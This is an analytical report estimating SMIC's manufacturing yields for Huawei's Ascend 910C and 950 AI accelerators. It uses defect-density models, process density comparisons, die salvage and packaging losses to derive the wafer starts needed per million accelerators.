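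Real defects also tend to cluster. A scratch, or a badly processed patch near the rim, can put many defects on a few dies and leave the rest clean. The negative binomial model allows for this with an extra parameter, $\alpha$:

$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{S D}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

A small $\alpha$ means strong clustering, and as $\alpha$ grows the formula approaches the Poisson formula. With 1.6 defects per die and $\alpha = 2$, a reasonable value for illustration, the yield is 31%, compared with 20% under the Poisson formula. A yield estimate that starts from a defect density therefore depends heavily on the choice of model.

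The choice of yield model matters much less for someone who starts from a reported yield, as every outsider looking at SMIC does. Both models must then give 20% for the 910B and can differ only for other die sizes. For a 400 mm² die, the Poisson model predicts 38% and the clustered model 33%.

### Twenty per cent or forty

Most published yields for SMIC's AI chips trace back to anonymous sources, and it is often unclear which chip the sources meant or how they defined "working".

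The 20% figure appeared in June 2024. TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024) relays a report by the Korean outlet ChosunBiz that the 910B's yield was still around 20% after more than half a year of mass production. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* points out that machine translations of the Korean disagreed. In some, four in five processors were unusable, while in others four in five had defects, a much milder claim. Tom's Hardware guessed that 20% were perfect and that Huawei could sell many of the others with parts switched off. It doubted that anyone would make the chip at a true yield of 20%, but that argument is weak if the Chinese state is willing to cover the losses.

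In November 2024 Reuters also reported a 20% yield, but for the 910C. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) cites this figure along with a reported 50% for the 910B. These are hard to reconcile because the 910C contains two 910B dies. The 20% may refer to complete packages. If a factory paired dies without testing them, and each had a 50% chance of working, both would work in only a quarter of packages, and assembly failures could easily lower that to 20%. But manufacturers normally test dies before joining them. Huawei may instead have set a higher standard for dies used in the 910C, its best product.

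The Financial Times then reported in February 2025 that yield had doubled in about a year, from 20% to "close to 40 per cent", as quoted by Wccftech, a hardware news site. The newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), it also reported that the improvement had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60%, in line with the industry standard for similar chips. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, applied the same figures to the 910C.

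CSIS's industry sources said this was wrong and that the yield was still 20%, counting only dies with no defects or none that affected performance. An unknown share of the other dies worked at reduced performance, and the rest didn't work at all. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted the reduced-performance dies as good.

The 60% target gives that suggestion some support. For 60% of the 910B's dies to be fully working, SMIC would need a defect density of 0.08 per cm², lower than the 0.11 implied for TSMC's 7nm process in 2020. A mature TSMC process may well reach 0.08. But SMIC lacks EUV, and CSIS says a shortage of inspection tools has held back its yield, so 0.08 would be a remarkable goal. The 60% target is much easier to believe if "yield" includes dies with a few parts switched off.

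Later figures don't settle which of the two estimates is right. An analyst at the bank Mizuho, quoted by Wccftech, estimated SMIC's yield at about 30% in 2025, midway between them. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, had a yield of roughly 20% on its largest dies, which SMIC makes on N+2. Morgan Stanley halved its forecast of revenue from Chinese AI chips because of SMIC's yield problems, as Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

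Bloomberg's figure is the most useful of these because it concerns a different customer, Cambricon, and suggests that large dies on N+2 were still difficult to make well after the Financial Times's report. But Cambricon is a smaller customer, and its designs may suit the process less well. The defect density implied by a 20% yield also depends on die size. If Cambricon's die were close to the 850 mm² limit, the implied density would be 0.19 per cm², noticeably lower than for a 910B with the same yield.

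CSIS expected SMIC's yield to rise well above 20% eventually, as more equipment arrived and its engineers gained experience by producing more. No comparable account from inside SMIC exists for 2026. On present evidence, 20% is the better-supported figure for fully working 910B dies in early 2025, and 40% is either a looser count of the same dies or a fair guess at what SMIC has achieved since. Both are worth using in the calculation.

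### Defect densities, and a check against phone chips

Rearranging the Poisson model gives the defect density from a yield:

$$D = \frac{-\ln Y}{S}$$

For the 910B's 6.66 cm² die, a 20% yield implies that SMIC's process had 0.24 defects per cm², a little over twice the defect density of TSMC's 7nm process in 2020. A 40% yield implies 0.14 defects per cm², about 1.3 times TSMC's density.

At the same defect densities, the 950's 4 cm² die would have yields of 38% and 58%. Rounding the densities first shifts these yields by up to a percentage point. The clustered model gives 33% and 55%. All four figures are too high if the 950's N+3 process has more defects than N+2, as a denser process usually does at first.

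A post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a defence discussion forum, says that SMIC must raise N+3's yield to at least 50% before it can mass-produce the 950. The source is weak, but its threshold falls between the two predictions. A 50% yield on a 400 mm² die requires a defect density of about 0.17 per cm². If the higher density is right, SMIC's yield was still below the threshold.

SMIC's phone processors provide an independent test of the models because they are made on the same lines and are much smaller. CSIS put their yield at 50% to 70%. Ahmad and Wagner measured the Kirin 9030 at about 140 mm² and found that the Kirin 9020, which SMIC made on N+2, is nearly the same size. The models predict the following yields for a die of that area.

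| 910B yield taken as true | Poisson model, phone chip | Clustered model, phone chip |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 63% |
| 40% | 82% | 79% |

The phone yields predicted from a 910B yield of 20% are at the top of CSIS's range or inside it, and those predicted from 40% are well above it. From phone yields of 50% to 70%, the Poisson model predicts 910B yields of only 4% to 18%, and the clustered model predicts 11% to 27%. If CSIS is right about the phones, these results are incompatible with 40% of 910B dies being free of defects.

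That condition matters because the phone range and the 20% figure both come from CSIS. Phone chips can also fail for reasons unrelated to defect density, such as running too slowly or using too much power.

Sadi and Guin note that a process has systematic defects as well as random ones. Systematic defects come from circuit patterns that the process prints badly, and the losses from them generally don't depend on the area of the layout. If they ruin 15% of dies of every size (an illustrative figure), a 20% yield on the 910B implies a random defect density of 0.22 per cm². The predicted phone chip yield then falls from 71% to 63%, and the 950's falls from 38% to 36%. Allowing for systematic defects therefore makes the 20% figure agree better with the phone chips and slightly reduces the benefit of smaller dies.

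### Selling dies with some cores switched off

In the Poisson model, any defect ruins the die, but an AI chip consists largely of identical cores and can run without a few of them. After testing a die, the manufacturer can blow electrical fuses on it to disconnect whatever doesn't work. CSIS says that designing for this kind of redundancy is nearly universal on advanced processes. Nvidia's full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, and the main version uses 132 of them, so a die can have as many as twelve faulty blocks and still sell as a normal H100.

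Huawei does the same. CSET found at least four models in the 910B's documentation, with 20 to 25 active cores. It also believes that Huawei lowered the top model from 25 cores to 24. Working only from specifications, CSET thought the die might have 32 cores, with low yields limiting Huawei to 25 at most. The die photographs show only 25 cores, so the 24-core version looks like a design with one spare.

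Huawei gets many more usable 910B dies if it requires only 24 of the 25 cores to work. At 0.24 defects per cm², 26 of the 80 dies on a wafer have exactly one defect, and Huawei can sell those in which the defect hit a core. The number it can sell this way depends on how much of the die the cores occupy. CSET gives 5.7 mm² for each core on the original 910. At that size, 25 cores cover about a fifth of the 910B's die, and accepting one bad core raises the yield from 20% to 27%. If the cores have grown to 10 mm², which is possible given the extra vector unit and SMIC's lower density, the yield rises to 32%. Using 24 cores lowers the die's peak speed by 4% and gives Huawei between a third and three fifths more dies to sell.

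Switching off more faulty cores soon stops raising yield, because a defect outside the cores, such as in the control circuits, still makes the die unusable. Even if Huawei could switch off any number of faulty cores, usable yield would reach only 28% with cores of 5.7 mm² and 37% with cores of 10 mm².

That makes it possible to test CSIS's explanation of the 40% figure. If the circuits that Huawei can switch off take up a share $r$ of the die, the highest usable yield is $Y^{1-r}$. To turn 20% into 40%, $r$ has to be 43%, or about 290 mm² of the 910B. The cores alone would have to be twice their original size to fill that area, but other parts of the die could contribute. CSET lists one model, the 910B4, with half the memory bandwidth and two memory stacks instead of four, which might be a way of using dies with a faulty memory connection. Huawei might also be able to switch off sections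 of the large cache. CSIS's explanation is therefore possible in theory, but only if Huawei can sell almost every die that can be salvaged, including some rather poor ones.

CSIS says there was little demand for reduced versions of Huawei's chips, unlike Nvidia's. With domestic accelerators scarce, that may have changed.

Sadi and Guin go further and ask whether a chip could keep using some of its faulty arithmetic units. They simulated faults in the units that multiply and add, then ran image-recognition networks on the simulated chips. With 5% of the units faulty, the networks lost less than 1% of their accuracy. They propose testing first for the faults that matter most, then sorting the chips that pass into grades. But they tested small networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-50. A lab running a months-long training job has good reason to avoid chips that make arithmetic errors, so for frontier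 training it is safer to assume that faulty units are switched off.

The wafer calculation has to count rescued dies at their actual computing power. A 910B with 20 of its 25 cores active has at most 80% of the full die's computing power, so a national total that combines a 40% yield with the full 800 TFLOPS for every 910C would be too high. The safest approach is to pair the full specification with the yield of fully working dies.

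### Good dies per wafer

The table shows results from both the Poisson and clustered models. The last column divides the Poisson figure by two, since both accelerators need two logic dies, and doesn't yet include assembly losses. A 950 has about five eighths of the 910C's peak 16-bit speed, so the gain in computing power per wafer is smaller than the gain in accelerators per wafer. With the 950, computing power per wafer is about 2.1 times as high at the higher defect density and about 1.6 times as high at the lower.

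| Die | Defects per cm² | Gross dies | Die yield | Good dies | Good dies, clustered model | Accelerators before assembly losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, 666 mm² | 0.24 | 80 | 20% | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Ascend 910C, 666 mm² | 0.14 | 80 | 40% | 32 | 32 | 16 |
| Ascend 950, 400 mm² | 0.24 | 143 | 38% | 54 | 47 | 27 |
| Ascend 950, 400 mm² | 0.14 | 143 | 58% | 82 | 79 | 41 |

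## What a 5nm-class process changes

SMIC made the 910B on N+2, so the defect densities of 0.24 and 0.14 per cm² are for that process. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 uses the newer N+3, which fits more circuitry into each square millimetre but needs more manufacturing steps, and those add defects and machine time. N+3 therefore saves wafers only if the gain in density outweighs the added defects. For a fab to produce more chips a month, the gain must also make up for the extra machine time.

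### What N+3 is

Most of what outsiders know about N+3 comes from dismantling the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process, and Ahmad and Wagner later cut through the chip and measured it under an electron microscope.

Logic circuits consist largely of standard cells, small blocks of transistors laid out in rows of fixed height. On N+3 the rows are 228 nm high and the transistor gates are 57 nm apart, compared with 252 nm and about 63 nm on N+2. Together, these reductions fit about 1.22 times as many cells into the same area.

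Ahmad and Wagner calculate a density of 113.4 million transistors per mm² for N+3. Dividing by 1.22 gives about 93 million for N+2. The table compares these with three TSMC processes and with N+4, SMIC's expected next step. The figure for TSMC's 5nm process comes from PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear*, and the figure for N3P, the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips, comes from Epoch AI.

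| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Relative to N+2 |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 (inferred) | 93 | 1.00 |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | 1.16 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | 1.22 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 138 | 1.48 |
| TSMC 5nm | 138 | 1.49 |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | 2.41 |

Transistor density figures depend on how they are calculated. Ahmad and Wagner use a weighted average of two common types of cell. Huawei's roadmap lists 155 million transistors per mm² for its 2025 Kirin, while Chen (2025) relayed a claim of about 125 million in *Kirin 9030*, before the teardown. Comparing figures calculated by different methods could easily suggest a full generation of progress that didn't happen, or hide one that did.

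Comparing parts of the Kirin 9020, made on N+2, with their counterparts in the Kirin 9030 gives a check on the 1.22 density factor. One type of processor core, whose design hardly changed, shrank in area by about 22%, partly because of better layout. A block of cache memory shrank by 18%, which corresponds to a density increase of almost exactly 1.22 times.

Sources disagree about whether to call SMIC's N+3 process 5nm-class or 7nm-class. *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (Design & Reuse, 2025) calls it "5 nm-class" and a full generation ahead of N+2. It cites the TechInsights teardown, but TechInsights describes N+3 as an evolution of SMIC's 7nm technology and "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner call it third-generation 7nm, and *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee,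 2026) calls it "7nm-class". Epoch AI uses both labels.

Density favors classing SMIC's N+3 as a 7nm process, since it is only about a fifth of the way from TSMC's N6 to TSMC's 5nm process. The label doesn't affect the wafer calculation, but it can lead readers of capacity reports to count wafers twice, because "SMIC's 5nm capacity" and "SMIC's third-generation 7nm capacity" may well be the same wafers.

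A denser process also doesn't guarantee proportionally more arithmetic. At 16-bit precision, the 950 peaks at 0.63 TFLOPS per mm² of logic die and the 910C at 0.60, a gain of only 4%. At 8 bits, the 950 does twice as much per mm² as the 910C. Huawei's Eric Xu described where some of the silicon went when he said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) that the 950 would devote more of its computing to vector processing and support several new number formats.

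### The cost of printing finer lines

SMIC's DUV machines can print lines about 80 nm apart in a single exposure. To make closer lines, chipmakers use self-aligned double patterning. They print lines at twice the final spacing, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and remove the original lines, which leaves two strips of film per printed line. Doing this twice, which is called quadruple patterning, leaves four strips per printed line.

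The lowest layer of wiring on N+2 has lines about 40 nm apart, which is about the tightest spacing double patterning can produce. On N+3 they are 32.5 nm apart, so SMIC needs quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner say this adds masks (the stencils that carry each pattern) and cost, and makes the process more sensitive to small misalignments between layers. A stray particle can also more easily break a thinner wire or bridge a narrower gap. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by Tom's Hardware, expected significant yield problems on N+3, mainly because of this tightly spaced wiring.

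Quadruple patterning needs more deposition and etching as well as more lithography. If SMIC is still short of deposition and etching tools, each N+3 wafer uses more time on the machines that limit the fab's output.

How much more is unclear. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the full mask set, but TechInsights sells those details to subscribers, and there is no public count of exposures or etches. The next two wiring layers on N+3 are still coarse enough for double patterning, so a loss of around 10% in monthly wafers is a more natural guess than a loss of half.

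### How many more defects N+3 can afford

Suppose Huawei takes a circuit that fills a die of area $S$ on N+2 and moves it to a process that is $k$ times as dense. The new die has area $S/k$, so roughly $k$ times as many fit on a wafer. Under the Poisson yield model, the two processes produce the same number of working dies per wafer when

$$k\,e^{-S D_{new}/k} = e^{-S D_{old}}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the highest defect density at which the new process still breaks even:

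$$D_{new} = k\left(D_{old} + \frac{\ln k}{S}\right)$$

The formula reflects two benefits of a smaller die. A die with 1/1.22 of the area averages the same number of defects when there are 1.22 times as many per cm², which accounts for the $k D_{old}$ part. The rest of the allowed defect density comes from fitting more dies on the wafer, so a somewhat smaller share of them has to work.

| Circuit | Area on N+2 | Area on N+3 | N+2 defects per cm² | Break-even on N+3 | Permitted rise |
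|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B die | 666 mm² | 546 mm² | 0.24 | 0.33 | 37% |
| Ascend 910B die | 666 mm² | 546 mm² | 0.14 | 0.21 | 48% |
| Ascend 950 die | 488 mm² | 400 mm² | 0.24 | 0.34 | 43% |
| Ascend 950 die | 488 mm² | 400 mm² | 0.14 | 0.22 | 58% |
| Phone chip | 171 mm² | 140 mm² | 0.24 | 0.43 | 81% |

For an AI die, defect density can rise by roughly 40% to 60% before N+3 needs more wafers than N+2. A phone chip can tolerate a much larger rise, which makes it a sensible first product for a new process.

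Some of the simplifications affect the limits. Smaller dies waste less of the wafer's edge, which raises the limits by up to about 0.01 per cm². Circuits that send signals off the die shrink very little on a new process, and an AI die has many of them. If a fifth of the 910B's die didn't shrink at all, the effective density gain would be 1.17 and the limit would drop from 0.33 to 0.31.

The table is based on chips per wafer. A comparison of chips per month from the same equipment uses $\ln(kv)$ instead of $\ln k$, where $v$ is the number of N+3 wafers the fab can complete for each N+2 wafer. At $v = 0.9$, the 950's limit falls from 0.34 to 0.32. At $v = 0.82$, the lost wafers cancel the extra dies per wafer, and defect density can rise by only 22%.

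Extra steps also lengthen the time each wafer spends in the fab. That delays the first accelerators from a new line, but it doesn't reduce monthly output unless the machines are already running at capacity.

### What anyone knows about N+3's yield

Published yields for SMIC's 5nm-class process come from models, forecasts and leaks, because a teardown can measure wire widths but not how many dies SMIC discarded. Most of these yield figures predate volume production.

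The most informative estimates come from a model by the consultant Sam Wang, whom Lapedus quotes in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* Wang modeled yields for three Huawei chips: a phone processor, a medium AI accelerator and a large one. The estimated yields ranged from 25% to 46% on a 7nm-class process, and from 15% to 36% on a 5nm-class one. Presumably the phone chip has the highest yield on each process and the large accelerator has the lowest.

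On those figures, the large accelerator's yield falls to 0.6 of its former level. Multiplying by N+3's density gain of 1.22 gives 0.73, so each wafer would produce about a quarter less working circuitry. For the phone chip, the result is 0.96, so output would barely change. If Wang assumed a true 5nm density, a wafer of large accelerators would still produce about a tenth less. Wang's estimates rest on "certain assumptions" that Lapedus doesn't spell out, so they are weak evidence about SMIC's actual yield. But they show that a fairly ordinary-looking fall in yield can cancel the benefit of a denser process for a large die.

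The other figures are softer still:

- Lapedus also quotes an analyst at the bank TD Cowen, who believed in mid-2025 that SMIC's "5.5nm" process was on a pilot line with yields below 20%. Pilot yields are normally poor.
- A Korean press report reposted on SemiWiki expected about 30%, before production had begun, and cited unnamed industry sources.
- PhoneArena relayed an analyst's claim of 20% at 3,000 wafers a month. The article was about the Kirin X90, a laptop chip that Wccftech says SMIC makes on its 7nm process, so the claim may not concern N+3 at all.
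- Wccftech reported a tipster's claim of 60% to 70%, along with another leaker's response that the tipster had made it up.

Few of these yield claims specify the chip. A 60% yield on a 140 mm² phone processor implies 0.36 defects per cm². At that defect density, only 23% of 400 mm² dies would work. The most optimistic rumour could therefore be true of the Kirin 9030 and still imply a low yield for the 950.

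### The 950 with more defects

Nobody outside the supply chain has a reliable defect density for N+3, so it makes sense to estimate the 950's yield using a much higher density than N+2's. At 0.40 defects per cm², two thirds above the higher N+2 figure, a 400 mm² die averages 1.6 defects and yields about 20%, the same as the 910B in early 2025. The Kirin 9030 would yield 57% at that density, which is within the range CSIS gave for SMIC's earlier phone chips, so the assumption is pessimistic but not absurd.

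About 29 of the 143 dies on a wafer then work. Each accelerator uses two dies, so at a packaging yield of 75%, a wafer produces 10.8 good packages.

| Accelerator and process | Defects per cm² | Die yield | Good packages per wafer | 16-bit PFLOPS per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, N+2 | 0.24 | 20% | 6 | 4.8 |
| Ascend 910C, N+2 | 0.14 | 40% | 12 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 950, N+3 | 0.40 | 20% | 10.8 | 5.4 |
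| Ascend 950, N+3 | 0.24 | 38% | 20 | 10.2 |
| Ascend 950, N+3 | 0.14 | 58% | 31 | 15.4 |

A million 950s a year would need about 7,700 wafer starts a month at 0.40 defects per cm², compared with about 4,100 at 0.24. In the pessimistic case, a wafer of 950s supplies only 13% more 16-bit computing than a wafer of 910Cs at N+2's higher defect density. For a lab that trains in 8-bit, the wafer of 950s supplies 2.25 times as much computing.

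A density of 0.40 is also above the 950's break-even of 0.34. If SMIC had made the same circuit on N+2, in 488 mm² dies at a density of 0.24, each wafer would have supplied about 13 accelerators instead of 10.8. Huawei could still have good reason to choose N+3, since it may expect yields to improve with practice or care more about saving power than saving wafers. The Kirin evidence on power is mixed. Ahmad and Wagner report that the 9030's smallest cores became 45% more efficient at integer work while its middle cores became 7% less efficient, and changes in core design account for part of both results.

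The pessimistic case is a stress test, and 0.24 is still a reasonable working figure for a process that has had some time to mature. Using 0.14 for the 950 is more optimistic because it assumes that the Financial Times's 40% for the 910B meant fully working dies and that N+3 has as few defects as N+2.

### Faster Ascends, similar silicon

Huawei plans to double computing power with each generation. Xu gave 8-bit peaks of 1 PFLOPS for the Ascend 950, 2 for the 960 and 4 for the 970, with the 960 due in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. Huawei has since brought the 960 forward by nine months, according to *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026).

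The number of wafers needed for a given amount of computing probably won't halve with each new chip. Epoch AI expects most of the 970's extra speed, like the 960's, to come from more silicon, because the 970's likely process, N+4, is only about 20% denser than N+3.

If Huawei got the whole performance gain from adding silicon, the 960 would need about 1,600 mm² of logic, twice as much as the 950. The 970 would need about 2,600 mm² on N+4. Silicon per PFLOPS would stay at 800 mm² for the 960 and fall to about 660 mm² for the 970, an 18% reduction over two generations. Better circuit design or higher clock speeds would reduce the silicon required, so these are upper estimates.

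The number of wafers also depends on how Huawei divides the silicon into dies. A 960 built from four 400 mm² dies would need the same number of wafers per unit of compute as a 950 built from two, apart from any extra packaging losses. A 960 built from two 800 mm² dies would need nearly three times as many at 0.24 defects per cm², and about twice as many at 0.14.

N+4 faces the same trade-off as N+3, with less room for error. Ahmad and Wagner project its density by assuming that SMIC reduces the cell height to 198 nm and the gate spacing to 54 nm. At least one more wiring layer would then need quadruple patterning, as would a second unless SMIC accepted less flexible routing. They expect the step to N+4 to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. By the break-even formula, a 400 mm² die made on N+3 at 0.24 defects per cm² could move to N+4 without needing more wafers only if N+4's defect density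 stayed below 0.35 per cm².

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two or more stacked layers of silicon. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per mm² for its first folded phone chip, but that counts only the chip's footprint, and both layers still have to come from wafers. Stacking makes the package more compact and can raise clock speed (by 13% on the phone chip, Huawei says). The shorter connections also save a little circuitry, but stacking doesn't make the silicon denser.

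Stacking can also waste good dies. If SMIC bonded untested dies that each had a 70% chance of working, about half the stacks would work. Epoch AI calculates that about 1% of stacks would work if the dies were 800 mm² and the defect density were the same. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. Before then, any large saving in wafers per unit of compute has to come mainly from better yields and chip design.

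## Losses between good dies and finished accelerators

By CSIS's figures, a quarter of Ascend 910Cs fail during assembly, and each failure wastes two good logic dies and a set of scarce memory stacks.

### From wafer to package

Much of the public detail about how Chinese firms assemble AI chips comes from SJ Semiconductor. SMIC and JCET, China's largest packaging firm, founded the company in 2014 (The Star, *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips*, 2026).

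While the dies are still part of the wafer, the packager forms microscopic metal bumps on each one to serve as its electrical contacts. One die can have hundreds of thousands of bumps, according to SJ Semiconductor's half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026). An automated tester presses fine needles against every die in turn to check its voltage, current, timing and function, and only dies that pass move on to the next step.

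The packager then grinds down the back of the wafer to thin it and cuts it into dies. Cutting can crack or chip the silicon, and the insulating layers in advanced chips are especially fragile. For its simpler single-die packages, SJ Semiconductor cuts through those layers with a laser, then uses infrared light to check all six faces of each die for hidden cracks.

Next, machines place the logic dies and memory stacks on the interposer and join the bumps. A slight misalignment or a stray particle can break a connection. The interposer can also fail. A silicon interposer has copper-filled holes through it, and the packager has to grind it thin enough to expose them. SJ Semiconductor fixes it to a temporary carrier to keep it from breaking. Large interposers also warp because their materials expand by different amounts when heated, and warping can pull joints apart.

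The loaded interposer then goes onto a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the package to the rest of the server. Larger packages are harder to keep flat, and SJ Semiconductor makes packages more than 75 mm on a side.

The final test runs the complete accelerator at roughly its working power. SJ Semiconductor is developing equipment that can test at 1,200 watts. A bare die is hard to power and cool that well during needle probing, so some die faults probably show up only in the final test.

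Once the memory stacks are attached, removing a bad one without damaging its neighbours is rarely practical, so the manufacturer usually scraps the whole package. At a 75% packaging yield, a factory has to assemble 1.33 million 910Cs to get a million that work. The 333,000 failures contain about 667,000 good logic dies and 2.7 million memory stacks. Replacing those dies takes about 3,500 of the 13,900 wafer starts a month.

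### How small losses add up

Suppose a package has $n$ parts and each has the same chance $p$ of being attached successfully and working afterwards. If the failures are independent, the packaging yield is roughly

$$P \approx p^n$$

The 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, so $n$ is 10. A packaging yield of 75% then implies that $p$ is $0.75^{1/10}$, or about 97.2%, which means that losing about 3% at each attachment is enough to ruin a quarter of the packages. That yield per attachment is poor compared with ordinary packages with one die and no interposer, which commonly yield over 99%, but it doesn't suggest a process in serious trouble.

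The 950DT should lose fewer packages because it has fewer parts. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's documentation indicates four HBM stacks, which with two logic dies makes six parts. At the same 97.2% survival rate per part, 84% of packages would survive. A wafer with 0.24 defects per cm² would then supply about 23 accelerators instead of 20, and a million 950DTs a year would need about 3,600 wafer starts a month instead of 4,100.

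That 84% is probably a little high. The 950 also seems to have separate input-output dies, and if there are two of them, the yield falls to 79%. Some failures, such as a broken interposer or a bad joint to the substrate, affect the package as a whole. If such failures ruined 10% of packages of either type, the 910C's 75% would imply a per-part rate of 98.2%, and the six-part 950DT would yield 81%. If every failure were of this kind, the 950DT would yield 75%, like the 910C. Using 75% for both chips is therefore cautious for the 950DT, whose yield could be up to about 12% higher.

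The 950PR may be easier to assemble. In the purported photograph, its memory sits too far from the logic to be HBM. Huawei may be mounting packaged memory chips on the substrate, and a factory can test such chips thoroughly before mounting them.

Later Ascend accelerators will probably be harder to package. If Huawei builds the 960 from four 400 mm² logic dies and eight memory stacks (both guesses), it will have 12 parts and, at the same per-part yield, a packaging yield of 71%. It would then need about 19% more logic wafers than a 950DT with a packaging yield of 84% to provide the same computing power.

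### Seventy, seventy-five or eighty per cent

The 75% comes from CSIS's industry sources. Epoch AI uses 80% in its estimate of Huawei's memory stockpile but doesn't explain why. Erich Grunewald's forecast of the computing power China will acquire in 2026 uses 70%. Patel and colleagues also model Chinese packaging yields as lower than those of ASE and Amkor, two of the largest packaging firms outside mainland China.

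CSIS's figure is the best supported because it is for a named product, the 910C, and comes from people in the industry. However, it is almost two years old, and the 910C's yield may have improved with practice since then.

The table shows the wafer starts a month needed for a million accelerators a year at each packaging yield.

| Accelerator | Defects per cm² | 70% | 75% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
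| Ascend 910C | 0.24 | 14,900 | 13,900 | 13,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.14 | 7,400 | 6,900 | 6,500 |
| Ascend 950 | 0.24 | 4,400 | 4,100 | 3,800 |
| Ascend 950 | 0.14 | 2,900 | 2,700 | 2,500 |

If the share of good dies that end up in finished accelerators falls from 80% to 70%, the number of wafers needed rises by 14%. That is small compared with the factor-of-two uncertainty in the 910B's die yield.

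Packaging yield matters much more when estimating what remains of a fixed stock. Epoch AI starts with about 10.4 million memory stacks for Huawei, subtracts those used in 2024 and 2025 at an 80% packaging yield, and finds enough left for 280,000 910Cs. The same calculation gives 215,000 at a 75% yield and 150,000 at 70%. A lower yield means past production used more of the stock and future production will waste more of the remainder.

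### Keeping the two yields apart

Multiplying die yield by packaging yield makes sense only if the manufacturer tests the dies before joining them. Suppose SMIC's 910B dies yield 20% and a factory pairs them at random. A wafer's 80 dies make 40 pairs, but both dies work in only 4% of pairs, or 1.6 per wafer. After packaging losses, 1.2 accelerators remain, compared with 6 with testing. Making a million 910Cs a year would take about 69,000 wafer starts a month, and each wafer would use up 320 memory stacks. In *核心新股周巡礼系列 9*, a broker's summary of SJ Semiconductor's prospectus, Chen and Li (2025) describe wafer testing as a necessary step in advanced packaging because the chips and the packaging are both so valuable.

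The split between die yield and packaging yield depends on how strict the wafer test is. A stricter test lowers die yield by rejecting more dies, but raises packaging yield because fewer bad dies end up in packages. The product of the two yields, 15% on CSIS's figures, changes much less than either yield. Combining one source's die yield with another's packaging yield can therefore count some failures twice or miss them.

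Published estimates sometimes leave out packaging losses. Patel and colleagues say that 13 million memory stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which is 13 million divided by the eight stacks in each 910C. At a 75% packaging yield, the same stacks would be enough for 1.2 million.

The 20% yield that Reuters reported for the 910C may already include packaging losses. If it is the share of all die pairs that became finished accelerators, a wafer would supply 8 accelerators, and making a million a year would take 10,400 wafer starts a month. Applying the 75% packaging yield as well would then count those losses twice and raise the answer to 13,900, a third too high.

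### Could packaging run out before wafers?

Epoch AI counts packaging among China's strengths, because JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have spent decades assembling chips for other companies. Asia Times considers the sector relatively immune to US technology controls. But Liao argues in *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* that advanced packaging increasingly determines how many AI chips companies can deliver.

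The disagreement is partly about what counts as packaging. China has plenty of capacity for ordinary packages, but an accelerator with HBM needs 2.5D packaging, which uses an interposer. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, and DIGITIMES names SJ Semiconductor as the main Chinese provider of something similar. Chen and Li cite a consultancy's estimate that the company earned about 85% of mainland China's 2.5D revenue in 2024. TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that one unnamed customer provides over 70% of the company's total revenue. Huawei is the obvious guess.

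SJ Semiconductor's prospectus describes a project that will add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging capacity. These appear to be the wafers that carry the interposers, so the number of packages depends on interposer size. The company's largest silicon interposers are about three times the size of a lithography field, or roughly 2,570 mm². By the formula used for logic dies, a wafer holds 14 interposers of that size, or 25 two-field interposers. If a 910C needs the three-field size and a 950DT the two-field size, which seems about right for the silicon each has to hold, the new capacity could produce about 2 million 910Cs or 3.6 million 950DTs a year at a 75% packaging yield.

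Both numbers are higher than the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But the project also covers packages for phone processors, and other AI chip designers will want a share. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take 46 million Ascend 950s, and about 13 projects of this size to package them.

Better die yields make packaging more likely to be the limit, because each logic wafer then supplies more packages to assemble.

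| Accelerator | Defects per cm² | Packages to assemble per logic wafer | Interposer wafers per logic wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.24 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.14 | 16 | 1.1 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.24 | 27 | 1.1 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.14 | 41 | 1.6 |

If SMIC devoted 20,000 wafers a month to 950DTs at the lower defect density, packagers would need about 33,000 interposer wafers a month, twice what SJ Semiconductor's project will add. Packagers also have other AI work to do. Patel and colleagues say JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack memory dies into HBM, which foreign memory makers do themselves.

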